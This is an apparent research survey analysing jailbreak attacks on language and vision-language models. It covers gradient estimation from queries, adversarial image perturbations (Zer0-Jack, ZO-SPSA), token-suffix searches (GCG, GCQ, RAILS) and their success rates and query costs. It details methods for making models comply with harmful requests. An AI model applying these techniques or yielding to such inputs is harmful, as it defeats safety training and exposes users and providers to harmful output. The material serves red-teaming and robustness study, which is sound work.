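Inputs have far fewer dimensions than weights, so even if a 20-token attack had no helpful structure, E could be at most 81,920, about 5.5 times the upper bound for GPT-2's weights. At that value, a step with 30 directions would be guaranteed about 1/2,700 of the progress of a gradient step. That may be tolerable for someone training a model on their own computers, where each evaluation takes only computation. An attacker who pays for each query or faces a query limit is less able to take thousands of poor steps.

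### Searching in a known subspace

The attacker can use fewer queries by searching only a subspace that contains most of the gradient. Suppose a subspace has k dimensions and the gradient's projection onto it has length c|g|. On a linear loss, N Gaussian directions within the subspace give an estimate with a cosine similarity of about

c × √(N/(N + k + 1)).

The smaller dimension k replaces d, but no number of queries can raise the similarity above c. The table compares searches in three 1,000-dimensional subspaces with a search over all 81,920 coordinates.

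| Where the attacker searches | 100 directions | 1,000 directions | Unlimited directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coordinates | 0.035 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Good subspace, c = 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Random subspace, c ≈ 0.11 | 0.033 | 0.078 | 0.11 |
| Bad subspace, c = 0.03 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.03 |

In training, the model's internal activations can be used to find good subspaces for perturbing the weights. When a layer multiplies its input activations by a weight matrix, each row of the gradient for that matrix is a weighted sum of those activations. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AGZO*, found that in most layers of GPT-2, the ten leading activation directions contained nearly the whole gradient. Restricting perturbations to such directions gave estimates closer to the true gradient than MeZO's and improved fine-tuning. A query-only attacker can't see the activations, and even if it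 could, this relationship wouldn't give a subspace for the input, because it applies to weight gradients.

For images, the attacker may know a subspace that contains the gradient from how the service processes uploads. If a service reduces a 1,024 by 1,024 image to 256 by 256 by averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, the attacker can change each block as a unit. This reduces the number of dimensions by a factor of 16 and loses none of the gradient. Patch-wise attacks also change neighbouring pixels together, but the gradient isn't guaranteed to lie in the subspace they search.

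As the table shows, a random subspace offers no advantage for a single estimate. Lang, Wang and colleagues (2026) still got better fine-tuning results with random subspaces in *Powering Up Zeroth-Order Training via Subspace Gradient Orthogonalization*. Their complete method, which also evens out the strengths of each estimate's components, matched MeZO's performance on a sentiment task with 24.7% of the queries. They argue that projection loses little because the gradients have low rank. But a random projection keeps the same share of the gradient's squared length on average whatever the gradient's rank, so low rank alone does not explain the improvement.

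### Using a surrogate's gradient as a guide

An attacker can also use the exact gradient of a surrogate model as a guide. Let ρ be the cosine similarity between this surrogate gradient and the target model's gradient. If ρ = 0.3 and d = 81,920, the direction of the surrogate gradient is as accurate as an estimate from about 8,100 Gaussian directions. Two queries to the target then measure the slope along that direction, including its sign, so a surrogate with ρ = −0.3 is just as useful.

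The attacker can then test random directions perpendicular to the surrogate gradient and add the results. Testing 999 of them raises the similarity from 0.30 to 0.32, compared with 0.11 for 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions without the surrogate. If the surrogate is useless, the attacker has wasted only one of the 1,000 directions.

A poor surrogate gradient does more harm if the attacker builds it into every perturbation. Suppose half of each perturbation's expected squared length lies along the surrogate gradient and the rest is spread evenly over all coordinates. The average estimate is then the covariance matrix times the true gradient, as with CMA-ES, so it leans heavily towards the surrogate. With ρ = 0.3, the estimate's similarity to the true gradient quickly approaches 0.3, and more queries barely raise it. With ρ = 0.01, the similarity stays near 0.01 even with unlimited queries,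 while an unguided search would exceed 0.01 after about eight directions.

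## Do gradient-estimating attacks on image inputs match white-box attacks?

Query-only attacks that estimate gradients on images have succeeded about as often as the white-box attacks in the same experiments. This is only weak evidence that the estimates resemble the true gradient, because in the closest comparison both attacks succeeded on almost every request, and the query-only attack tested far too few directions to recover the gradient.

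### Why attackers estimate gradients on images

Multimodal language models accept images along with text, so an attacker can keep the wording of a request fixed and change the image until the attack loss falls. Chen, Wang and Wei (2024) chose images in *Zer0-Jack* because colour values are nearly continuous, whereas inaccurate gradient estimates do much more damage in a search over discrete tokens. Most query-only attacks on text do not estimate gradients.

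The methods come from earlier attacks on image classifiers. ZOO, published in 2017, adapted a white-box attack by replacing its gradients with central differences, one pixel value at a time. *Query-efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) found that ZOO could make a classifier mislabel all 1,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, with an average of 8,192 queries per image. A 2018 attack based on natural evolution strategies used random Gaussian directions, which reduced the number of queries but changed the images more. In 2023, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* used random directions against models that describe images. The score was the similarity between the model's description and a chosen text.

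### Zer0-Jack

Zer0-Jack divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. For each patch in turn, it draws one random direction of length 1, makes a two-point gradient estimate from two queries, and updates the patch before starting the next.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on three open multimodal models, each built on a 7-billion-parameter language model. They paired each of 100 requests from Harmful Behaviors, a set compiled by Zou and colleagues, with a random photograph. They also used the 168 text-image pairs in MM-SafetyBench-T. GPT-4 judged whether each reply was harmful. The white-box attack optimised the image with exact gradients. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

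| Model | Harmful Behaviors: original image | White-box | Zer0-Jack | MM-SafetyBench-T: original image | White-box | Zer0-Jack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 11 | 93 | 95 | 39.9 | 96.4 | 98.2 |
| LLaVA1.5 | 1 | 91 | 90 | 14.3 | 95.2 | 95.8 |
| INF-MLLM1 | 1 | 86 | 88 | 26.2 | 97.6 | 96.4 |

Zer0-Jack and the white-box attack never differ by more than two successes out of 100 requests or three out of 168, differences that chance could easily explain. On a 70-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4, Zer0-Jack succeeded on 92% of the 100 requests and 95.8% of the 168, but the white-box attack ran out of GPU memory, so the two can't be compared at that size.

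Success rates this close to 100% don't show how accurate the gradient estimates are. An attack succeeds once the loss is low enough for the model to comply, and an attacker with a poor estimate can reach that loss by taking more steps. Zer0-Jack's algorithm also doesn't limit how much the image can change, so the random part of each update doesn't reduce how much further the attack can change it.

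Chen and colleagues report an average of 55 iterations for Zer0-Jack and 40 to 50 for the white-box attack. If a Zer0-Jack iteration is a full sweep over the patches, as in the outer loop of their algorithm, it takes 98 queries, so 55 iterations would take 5,390. Computing the white-box attack's 50 gradients takes at most about as much computation as 300 evaluations. Zer0-Jack's 5,390 queries would test 2,695 directions, and even if the gradient never changed, the combined estimate would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 with the true gradient.

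When Chen and colleagues let the white-box attack update the image patch by patch, as Zer0-Jack does, the white-box attack could outperform Zer0-Jack. The two attacks therefore match in the table partly because the white-box attack used there was not as strong as it could have been.

### What do the patches gain?

Chen and colleagues argue that patches reduce the estimation error because each update involves only 3,072 numbers, about 2% of the 150,528 in the whole image. This is true of a single patch, but the attacker has to estimate gradients for 49 patches to cover the image.

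Suppose the loss is linear and the directions are Gaussian. By the error formula for N directions, the mean squared error for one patch is 3,073 times the squared length of that patch's part of the gradient. Adding up the patches gives 3,073|g|² for the sweep. With the same 98 queries, the attacker could instead test 49 directions across the whole image, for an error of

150,529/49 × |g|² ≈ 3,072|g|².

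The cosine similarity is 0.018 either way. Directions of fixed length, which Zer0-Jack uses, change these errors by less than 0.1%.

Using patches does not reduce the harm from curvature either. Most of the harm from an inaccurate update comes from the total curvature of the loss. If that curvature is divided equally among the patches, it does as much harm in a sweep through them as in one step of the same size based on 49 whole-image directions.

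Yet Chen and colleagues found that patches 64 pixels wide did worse than patches 32 pixels wide, which they attribute to the greater noise in higher-dimensional estimates. The number of queries may also matter. The algorithm tests one direction per patch in each sweep, so larger patches mean fewer queries for the same number of sweeps. Treating the whole image as one patch would leave the attacker with two queries per sweep instead of 98. Chen and colleagues don't report equalising the number of queries. But query counts can't explain everything, because patches 24 pixels wide also did slightly worse than the 32-pixel ones. They suggest this is because very small patches contain too little global information.

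Patches also helped the white-box attack, which has no sampling error to reduce. One likely reason is that the attacker recomputes the gradient after each patch, so a sweep makes 49 updates instead of one. A query-only attacker can get the same benefit without patches by updating the whole image after testing each direction.

Patches could save queries if most of the gradient lay in a few of them and the attacker knew which, but Zer0-Jack visits all of them equally often. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization*, which uses next-token scores, instead reduces the dimension by limiting changes to low-frequency patterns, which vary slowly across the image. This reduces the error only to the extent that the gradient lies among these patterns.

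Chen and colleagues also varied the image size, which is the closest they come to testing the effect of input dimension. Success changed little between images 224, 256 and 448 pixels wide. But they kept the patches at 32 pixels, so a sweep of the largest image takes 392 queries, four times as many as for the smallest. Because the number of directions per sweep grew in proportion to d, the formula predicts a constant cosine similarity. The result is therefore no evidence that a fixed number of queries achieves more in higher dimensions.

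### One comparison per step

*Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (Guan, Jin and Wang, 2026) uses a much cruder estimate. Its attack, ZO-SPSA, perturbs the whole image along one Gaussian direction per step, with a radius of 0.0001. It divides the difference in loss by each coordinate of the direction, then keeps only the signs. Spall's conditions rule out dividing by Gaussian numbers, but this does no harm here because dividing by a number gives the same sign as multiplying by it.

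Each update therefore depends only on which of the two perturbed images had the lower loss. Every pixel value then moves by the same amount, in the direction it was perturbed in the lower-loss image. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) attacks images without estimating gradients, using random search based on comparisons.

Discarding the size of the slope makes the updates moderately less accurate. If the loss is linear and no small group of pixels dominates the gradient, a sign update has an average cosine similarity of about 2/(π√d) to the ideal step. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is 0.0016, compared with 0.0021 for an ordinary two-point estimate from one direction. When many updates are added together, it takes about 2.5 times as many directions to reach the same low similarity with signs as with ordinary estimates. With a constant gradient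 and no limit on the image, the total movement after 50,000 updates would have a similarity of 0.34 with signs and 0.50 with ordinary estimates.

Guan and colleagues ran ZO-SPSA for 50,000 iterations, compared with 5,000 for the white-box attack VAJA. ZO-SPSA took 48 hours on LLaVA, compared with 6 for VAJA, and 22 hours on InstructBLIP, compared with 3. But ZO-SPSA used about half as much memory as VAJA on LLaVA, which is a reason to estimate gradients even when the attacker has the weights.

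ZO-SPSA looks for one image that works with many requests. Guan and colleagues tested it on 100 harmful requests, with no limit on the changes to the image. Judging the replies by hand, they found success rates of 83% on InstructBLIP, 73% on LLaVA and 60% on MiniGPT-4. Zer0-Jack's rates were higher, but it optimised a separate image for each request. To compare ZO-SPSA with VAJA, Guan and colleagues paired their images with 1,225 text fragments chosen to provoke toxic replies. The table shows the percentage of replies in which an automatic classifier, Perspective API, found at least one kind of toxicity. The limit of 16/255 is the most that any pixel value could change, on a scale from 0 to 1.

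| Model | No attack | White-box, limit 16/255 | ZO-SPSA, limit 16/255 | White-box, no limit | ZO-SPSA, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 34.2 | 61.3 | 55.5 | 55.7 | 64.0 |
| LLaVA | 9.2 | 30.3 | 61.4 | 50.6 | 60.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 34.8 | 53.6 | 47.4 | 66.0 | 54.1 |

These rates are far from 100%, so better gradients could still raise them. But neither attack is consistently ahead. A one-bit estimate can't be more accurate than the exact gradient, so ZO-SPSA's lead of about 31 points on LLaVA under the limit must have another cause. The white-box attack, VAJA, also did worse on InstructBLIP without a limit than with one. An unlimited attacker can use any image that a limited attacker can, so VAJA clearly did not find the most effective image when it had no limit.

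The toxicity rate also varied widely during the optimisation. In a test with a radius of 0.00001, it was 39.7% after 5,000 iterations, 54.0% after 10,000 and 36.0% after 30,000. Guan and colleagues found that the loss fluctuated within a range instead of falling steadily. Stopping an attack at a different iteration can therefore change the toxicity rate by as much as the attacks in the table differ from each other.

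A smaller test on MiniGPT-4 had equally mixed results. It used 40 harmful instructions in four categories, and GPT-4o judged the model's replies under ZO-SPSA. Averaged over the categories, ZO-SPSA's success rate was 10.5 points below VAJA's when pixel values could change by up to 32/255, and 6.3 points above it at 64/255. Guan and colleagues don't say whether GPT-4o also judged the replies under VAJA, and using a different judge could explain differences of this size.

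### Do the perturbations survive rounding?

The convergence theorem requires the smoothing radius σ to shrink faster than d^(−1/2) as the dimension d grows. This condition constrains how σ changes along a sequence of dimensions, so no single image size can satisfy or violate it. For example, σ = 100/d and σ = 0.001/d both satisfy it, although the first radius is 100,000 times the second at every d. For a 224 by 224 colour image, d^(−1/2) is 0.0026, which is smaller than the smallest step in an ordinary image file (1/255, or 0.0039), but this does not show that image files are too coarse for the average estimate to converge. Whether a particular radius is small enough depends on how much the gradient changes over a distance of σ√d.

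Rounding does limit these attacks in practice. Suppose the attacker starts from an ordinary image and saves the two perturbed copies with 8 bits per colour value. With σ = 0.0026, about 45% of the values change by at least one step, so the copies differ and the model can return different losses. With ZO-SPSA's radius of 0.0001, a value changes only if its Gaussian number exceeds about 19.6 in size, which practically never happens. Both copies are then identical to the original, and the estimated slope is zero.

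Zer0-Jack's perturbations are smaller still. Its success rate on MiniGPT-4 was highest, at 95%, with a smoothing parameter of 0.0001, and fell to 43% at 0.01 and 11% at 0.000001. This fits the usual trade-off, in which larger values add bias and smaller ones add numerical error. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.0001 changes each value in a patch by about 1/2,000 of the step between adjacent pixel levels. Even at 0.01, the change is about 1/20 of a step. The tests therefore presumably used unrounded images, which researchers can feed to a model on their own computer but an outside user generally can't upload.

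In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked DeepSeek-OCR, a model that transcribes images of documents. They rounded every query image and then compressed it to a JPEG file. They considered perturbation radii of up to four pixel steps, because compression could erase smaller ones. The attacker saw only the transcription and scored it by its similarity to the original one. An attack succeeded if it reduced the similarity to 5% or less. In a pilot with at most 181 queries per page, the attack failed on all nine pages. On a demonstration page outside the pilot, the model fell into a loop and its output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters, but the similarity was 5.7%, just above the threshold.

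Sun and colleagues emphasise that the number of queries per step does not depend on the image's dimension, but the accuracy of the gradient estimate does. They used four directions per step, which for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels gives a cosine similarity with the true gradient of about 0.001, even with exact scores and no rounding. They did not run a white-box attack for comparison, so the pilot can't separate the effect of poor estimates from those of compression, text-only feedback and a small budget.

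### Measured similarity to the true gradient

Researchers could measure how accurate these estimates are by comparing them with the true gradient, since the models in these experiments are open. No one appears to have published the cosine similarity between estimated and true input gradients for any language model, including multimodal ones. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Guan and colleagues report it, so the similarities given above for their attacks are calculated for a linear loss.

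Researchers have compared estimated gradients with true gradients for the weights of language models. Lin and colleagues found very small similarities when fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B. *AIM-ZO* (2026) found that as the search subspace grew, it contained more of the gradient, but estimates from a single direction became less aligned with the gradient. The formula for a k-dimensional subspace predicts this pattern when k grows faster than the captured share of the gradient's squared length.

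The closest evidence on inputs comes from an image classifier. Du and colleagues compared estimated and exact gradients for ResNet-34 on 64-by-64-pixel images with 12,288 values each. They tested ZOO and their own meta attack, which trains a network on the gradients of other classifiers and then adjusts the network's predictions with queries to the target.

| Attack | Goal | Cosine similarity | Average queries per attack | Success rate |
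|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Any wrong label | 0.395 | 25,344 | 100% |
| ZOO | A chosen wrong label | 0.363 | 88,966 | 60% |
| Meta attack | Any wrong label | 0.356 | 3,268 | 99% |
| Meta attack | A chosen wrong label | 0.225 | 12,897 | 54% |

A single estimate from random Gaussian directions would need about 2,300 directions, or 4,500 queries, to reach a similarity of 0.395 at this image size. The meta attack came close to that accuracy with fewer queries for the entire attack because it had already been trained on the gradients of surrogate models.

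ZOO succeeded on every image in the easier task even though its estimates were far from the true gradient. When it had to make the model output a chosen label, its estimates were only slightly less similar to the true gradient, but its success rate fell by 40 percentage points. The accuracy an estimate needs therefore depends heavily on the attacker's goal.

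## How well does the exact gradient predict the effect of changing a token?

The exact gradient predicts the effect of a token replacement poorly. It gives the slope of the attack loss at the current input, but a replacement moves the input a fixed distance, and the slope can change a lot along the way. A query-only attacker with a perfect gradient estimate would have the same problem. White-box attacks on text therefore use the gradient only to choose which replacements to test, and then query the model to measure the loss of each one, which takes most of their computation.

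### From a slope to a score for every token

Let e be the embedding of the token at some position, g the gradient of the attack loss f with respect to e, and e_v the embedding of another token v. Raising v's entry in the one-hot vector by a small ε moves e by ε·e_v and changes the loss by about ε(g·e_v). The token gradient for v is therefore the dot product g·e_v.

Replacing the current token with v moves the embedding by δ = e_v − e. A Taylor expansion gives

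f(e_v) − f(e) = (g·e_v − g·e) + R,

where R is the remainder that the slope leaves out. Since g·e is the same for every candidate at a position, ranking candidates by token gradient is the same as ranking them by predicted change. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, R is at most L|δ|²/2, the smoothness bound that Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) use in *TAO-Attack*.

The gain that the gradient predicts from replacing a token grows in proportion to the distance between the old and new tokens' embeddings, while the possible error grows with the square of that distance. An attacker who changes pixels can make the step small enough that the error is negligible, but one who replaces tokens can't, because the distances between tokens are fixed. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which searches for tokens that models handle badly, attributes the errors of earlier gradient-based searches to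 using Taylor expansions far from the current token.

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, the loss is f(x, y) = x² + y², and the current token is at (2, 1). The loss there is 5, the gradient is (4, 2), and R equals the squared distance between the current token and its replacement.

| Candidate | Embedding | Token gradient | Predicted change | Remainder | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
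| A | (−3, 1) | −10 | −20 | 25 | +5 |
| B | (1, 0) | 4 | −6 | 2 | −4 |
| C | (2, −0.5) | 7 | −3 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| D | (3, 1) | 14 | +4 | 1 | +5 |

Token A ranks first by gradient, but switching to it doubles the loss. The slope towards A is correct at the current token's embedding, and moving the embedding a fifth of the way to A would lower the loss by 3, but no token lies at that point.

When embeddings have thousands of dimensions, token changes also rarely align well with the direction of steepest descent. If the differences between embeddings pointed in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the best aligned of 32,000 tokens would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.065 with that direction. An attacker who could move that one embedding anywhere could match this alignment with a gradient estimate from about 17 random directions. Real embeddings are not random, so the actual similarity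 may differ.

### The gradient as a filter

Early attacks relied more on the ranking. HotFlip (2018) took the token with the lowest gradient. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) warned that the approximation might be loose and measured the actual loss for 50 candidates at each position. GCG applies the same idea to every position it is allowed to change.

*Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives GCG's original settings. At each step, GCG shortlists the 256 tokens with the lowest gradients at each position. It draws 512 single-token replacements at random from these shortlists, runs the model on each and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Over 500 steps, that takes 256,000 loss evaluations and 500 gradients. Even if a gradient takes as much computation as five evaluations, the gradients account for about 1% of the total.

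For 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000, the shortlists contain 5,120 of the 639,980 possible replacements, or 0.8%. GCG uses the gradient to rule out the other 99.2%. The attack can succeed even if the gradient orders the replacements within each shortlist almost randomly, as long as enough of them are good.

### How good is the ranking?

The order within the shortlist appears to be nearly random. Li, Li and colleagues optimised a single token for 100 steps and, at every tenth step, compared the gradient ranking of the top 64 candidates with their ranking by actual loss. Over the 640 samples, the agreement was 0.044, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The standard error for a sample this size is about 0.04, so the result is consistent with no relation.

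A low correlation among the top 64 candidates is partly due to how they were selected. These tokens all have very low token gradients, so their gradients differ little from one another. If token gradients and actual changes in loss followed a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.17 over a vocabulary of 32,000 would fall to about 0.044 among the top 64.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) found a similar pattern outside attacks, in a search for text that strongly activates chosen internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Among candidates from the 1,024 tokens ranked best by the gradient, the helpful ones were spread almost evenly over the ranks, although the best ranks supplied a disproportionate share of the total improvement. Among candidates from the whole vocabulary, better-ranked tokens helped more often. The gradient therefore separated promising regions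 of the vocabulary from unpromising ones, but was much less useful for ordering the promising tokens.

They also tested tokens to which the model assigned a high probability of coming next. Many of those that helped had poor gradient ranks, so a gradient shortlist would have excluded them. The worst-ranked of these were mostly punctuation and formatting.

GCG also ignores part of what the gradient predicts, because it picks positions at random. The predicted change is g·e_v − g·e, so a high token gradient for the current token, g·e, makes every replacement at that position look better. This affects the comparison between positions but not the ranking within one. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) followed GCG for 1,000 steps and found that the best replacements usually removed a token whose own gradient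 was positive. Limiting the search to such positions and changing several tokens at once raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 54% to 74%, but the result doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

### Where the linear prediction breaks down

In *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested how well the gradient at each layer predicts actual changes in the loss. They ran GCG against Llama-2-7B-Chat to obtain an adversarial input, then computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each layer's activations. They then changed the adversarial tokens at random several times, recording the new activations and loss each time. If the loss were linear in a layer's activations, their projection onto the gradient would have a correlation of 1 with the loss.

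When the linear prediction used the activations at all positions, its correlation with the actual effect exceeded 0.8 after the 14th layer. At the middle layer, the correlation was very weak for activations at the adversarial tokens, which the attacker changes, but high for those at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of its reply. The experiment measured activations inside the model, so it doesn't give a correlation for the token gradient itself.

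Li, Guo and colleagues then changed the backward pass. Each block of a language model adds the output of a module to the block's input, so the gradient flows back both through the module and directly through the addition. In most blocks, these two contributions pointed in partly opposite directions. When the researchers halved the module's contribution, the share of attacks that made the model produce the exact target text rose from 54% to 72%. When they reduced the direct contribution instead, the share fell to zero.

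A second modification replaced the gradient at one token position in a middle layer with the difference between the activations at the start of the attack and the current ones. It produced exact matches in 70% of attacks when used alone and 87% when combined with the first modification. On the same 100 requests, the attack success rate rose from 38% to 68% according to the HarmBench judge, an automatic classifier of harmful replies. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for four models. The first two columns use 20 candidates per step, except for Phi3-Mini, which uses 160.

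| Model | Exact gradient | Modified gradient | Exact gradient, 512 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 54 | 87 | 60 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 37 | 62 | 58 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 73 | 94 | 95 |
| Phi3-Mini-4K-Instruct | 60 | 81 | 70 |

The modified vector produced better shortlists than the gradient of the loss, even though it was designed to differ from that gradient. Cosine similarity to the true gradient is therefore a poor measure of how useful a vector is for choosing tokens. On Mistral and Llama-2-13B, testing more candidates closed most or all of the gap but required much more computation. On Llama-2-7B, the modified attack took 3 minutes per request, while GCG with 512 candidates took 85.

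### Direction and distance

The predicted gain from a replacement is |g| × |δ| × c, where c is the cosine similarity between δ and the direction of steepest descent. A badly aligned token can therefore outrank a well-aligned one if its |δ| is large enough. Xu and colleagues first keep the candidates with the highest c, then sample among them, favoring larger predicted gains.

The smoothness bound gives a reason for this. A replacement is certain to lower the loss if |δ| is less than 2c|g|/L, so a higher cosine similarity c allows a longer jump. But the method doesn't limit the length of the jump. In the two-coordinate example, B has the highest cosine similarity (0.95) and A the second highest (0.89). Keeping one candidate would select B, but keeping two would also include A, which the sampling would then almost always choose.

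In tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, ranking by direction first raised GCG's success rate from 55% to 65% and cut the average number of iterations from 702 to 620. Preferring larger predicted gains without the direction filter left the success rate at 55%. All the success rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 requests, so the improvement may be two more successful requests. Changing the loss had a larger effect, with success rising to 100% and iterations falling to 261 when Xu and colleagues also penalised refusals and dropped a target phrase that made the model admit to causing harm.

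Li, Li and colleagues instead add a penalty proportional to |δ| to each token gradient. In the two-coordinate example, a penalty of 5 per unit of distance ranks B first, C second and A third, which matches the order of the actual changes in loss. In their single-token test, a penalty raised the agreement between the predicted and actual rankings from 0.044 to 0.285.

Their attack experiments used 32,000 evaluations per request and measured success by the average harmfulness rating from two automatic judges. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG reached an average loss of 0.350. Drawing candidates mostly from the top ranks, while skipping inputs already tested, gave 0.347. Adding the distance penalty lowered the loss to 0.268. Favouring the top ranks therefore helped little until the distance penalty improved the ranking.

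More evaluations largely made up for GCG's worse ranking. With 32,000 evaluations, GCG scored 58.2% and Faster-GCG 66.0%. With 256,000, they scored 65.5% and 67.2%. At the smaller budget, the average scores over five models were 65.8% for GCG, 66.7% for TAO-Attack and 69.5% for Faster-GCG. TAO-Attack beat GCG on three of the models and lost on two, so its complete method is not consistently better.

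### Replacing the exact gradient with a prediction

If the gradient only has to supply a shortlist, an approximation that takes less compute might be enough. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) replaced GCG's backward pass with a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the model's activations. To fit the formula for HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, they computed exact gradients for 16,640 inputs generated from GCG runs on 80 requests. They left the rest of GCG unchanged, so it still chose replacements by measured loss.

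They ran 25 steps on 320 other requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, a similar set. As a baseline, they appended one random suffix to each request, without any search. The table gives attack success rates in percent. A different automatic judge scored each set.

| Model and requests | Random suffix | Exact gradient | Predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 5.9 | 49.4 | 50.9 |
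| Qwen2.5-3B, JailbreakBench | 1.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, HarmBench | 8.1 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, JailbreakBench | 6.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |

Attacks using the two kinds of gradient did about equally well, and predicting the gradient made each attack roughly 1.5 to 3 times as fast. On Qwen3-4B, attacks using either kind succeeded on at most 5% of requests.

The baseline shows that random text doesn't explain these results, but it can't show how much the gradient contributes, because both versions of GCG chose replacements by measured loss and the random suffixes weren't selected that way. A fairer control would draw the shortlist at random and still choose from it by measured loss. Without that control, the equal success rates could be due to accurate predictions or mostly to the selection by measured loss.

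Results from embedding attacks support the second explanation, because in these attacks the attacker follows the gradient without testing alternatives. After ten steps on Qwen2.5-3B, attacks using exact gradients succeeded on 72.1% of HarmBench requests, and those using predicted gradients succeeded on 18.7%. In a separate one-step test on the same model, average cosine similarities between the predicted and exact gradients ranged from 0.33 to 0.43. Ciosek and colleagues don't report cosine similarities for the token attacks.

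### What accuracy does a shortlist need?

Ciosek and colleagues point out that a predicted gradient only has to put enough useful replacements on the shortlist. The number needed depends on how many candidates the attacker can test, so there is no fixed minimum accuracy. It is more useful to compare the work needed to obtain a gradient with the number of loss evaluations it saves.

This rough calculation assumes that exact token gradients have a correlation of 0.17 with the actual changes in loss over the whole vocabulary, the value that would explain the 0.044 in the single-token test. It also assumes that embeddings point equally in all directions and that an estimate's errors are unrelated to the Taylor remainder. An estimate with cosine similarity c to the exact gradient then has a correlation of 0.17c with the actual changes. The table shows how many replacements an attacker would need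 to draw at random from the whole vocabulary to match the best of 512 drawn from a shortlist. The estimates from random directions are for a 20-token attack with 81,920 embedding coordinates.

| Gradient behind the shortlist | Cosine similarity | Equivalent number of random replacements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 512 |
| Estimate from 100 random directions | 0.035 | 540 |
| Estimate from 10,000 random directions | 0.33 | 850 |
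| Prediction from activations | 0.4 | 940 |
| Exact gradient | 1 | 2,300 |

For an attacker with the weights, an exact gradient saves about 1,800 evaluations per step and takes about as much compute as a few evaluations. Even a prediction with a similarity of 0.4 is worthwhile, because it saves over 400 evaluations per step and takes almost no compute once the attacker has fitted the formula.

With the same accuracy, a query-only attacker would use more queries to estimate the gradient than the estimate would save. Estimating it from 100 directions, with two opposite perturbations per direction, takes 200 queries and saves about 30. With 10,000 directions, it takes 20,000 queries and saves about 340. If the slope predicted every replacement perfectly, the savings would rise to about 190 and 7,400 queries respectively, still fewer than the estimates require. These figures also assume that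 the attacker can perturb embeddings, which an ordinary text interface doesn't allow.

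## What do query-only attacks on text use in place of a gradient estimate?

Most query-only attacks on text use the model's responses to choose between complete candidate inputs. The attacker changes a few tokens, often at random, queries the model with the result and keeps the change if it seems to help. GCG makes its final choice similarly, by measured loss, and uses the gradient only to shortlist candidates. A query-only attacker therefore needs another way to narrow down the candidates, and random choice works fairly well.

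The attacks differ mainly in what the attacker can observe. Some need the probability of a target reply, some have the model pick the better of two inputs, and in the most restricted ones the attacker sees only whether a safety filter blocked the query.

### A surrogate model's shortlist

In 2024, Hayase and colleagues split each step of GCG between two models. The attacker uses a surrogate on their computer to find promising candidates, then chooses among them using the target model's log-probabilities. Some tests used gradients from the surrogate. The main attack, greedy coordinate query (GCQ), used only the surrogate's losses on thousands of randomly changed inputs, and the attacker queried the target with the best few.

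The attack had to make the model produce an exact harmful string, a stricter goal than in most attacks. Against a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GCQ used the surrogate to rank 8,192 candidates per step and sent 32 to OpenAI. It succeeded on 79.6% of 574 strings for at most 10 cents each, and on 86.0% for at most 20 cents. Much of this success depended on a well-chosen starting text, which produced 28% of the strings before any search. With random starting text, the attack succeeded on only 2 of 20 strings.

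Access to the target's scores made a large difference. When Hayase and colleagues optimised inputs entirely on Vicuna 13B, an open model, none of them worked on the smaller Vicuna 7B. When they used Vicuna 13B to shortlist candidates and Vicuna 7B's scores to choose among them, 38.8% of attacks succeeded, about half the 79.1% rate when they used Vicuna 7B for both steps.

### Random search on returned probabilities

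*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) describes RAILS, an attack that doesn't use a surrogate. RAILS tests 1,024 random token changes per iteration and continues from the candidate with the lowest loss. It needs the probability of every token in the target opening, including unlikely ones. Many commercial services don't return these probabilities, and the direct tests used open models.

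On requests from HarmBench, RAILS succeeded 90.2% of the time on Llama 2 7B, 92.7% on Llama 3 8B and 100% on three other models. These rates are all multiples of 1/41, which suggests that the test used 41 requests. For GCG, the paper quotes earlier results of 43.9% on Llama 2 7B and 9.0% on Llama 3 8B.

Those figures don't isolate the effect of the gradient. RAILS saves candidates from the whole search, uses an automatic judge to test the replies to 100 of them, and then makes up to 20 attempts per request. GCG normally submits only the input with the lowest loss, and that input may make the model agree at first and then refuse.

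A more even test on Llama 2 gave the basic random search and GCG 250,000 loss evaluations each, 20 tokens to change and one final attempt. Random search succeeded on 42% of requests (±4 points) and GCG on 45% (±5 points). With a modified loss, selection among saved candidates and repeated attempts, RAILS reached 80%. It still reached 77% without the modified loss and 78% without the repeated attempts, so selecting among candidates probably accounts for most of the gain. A white-box attacker could select candidates in the same way.

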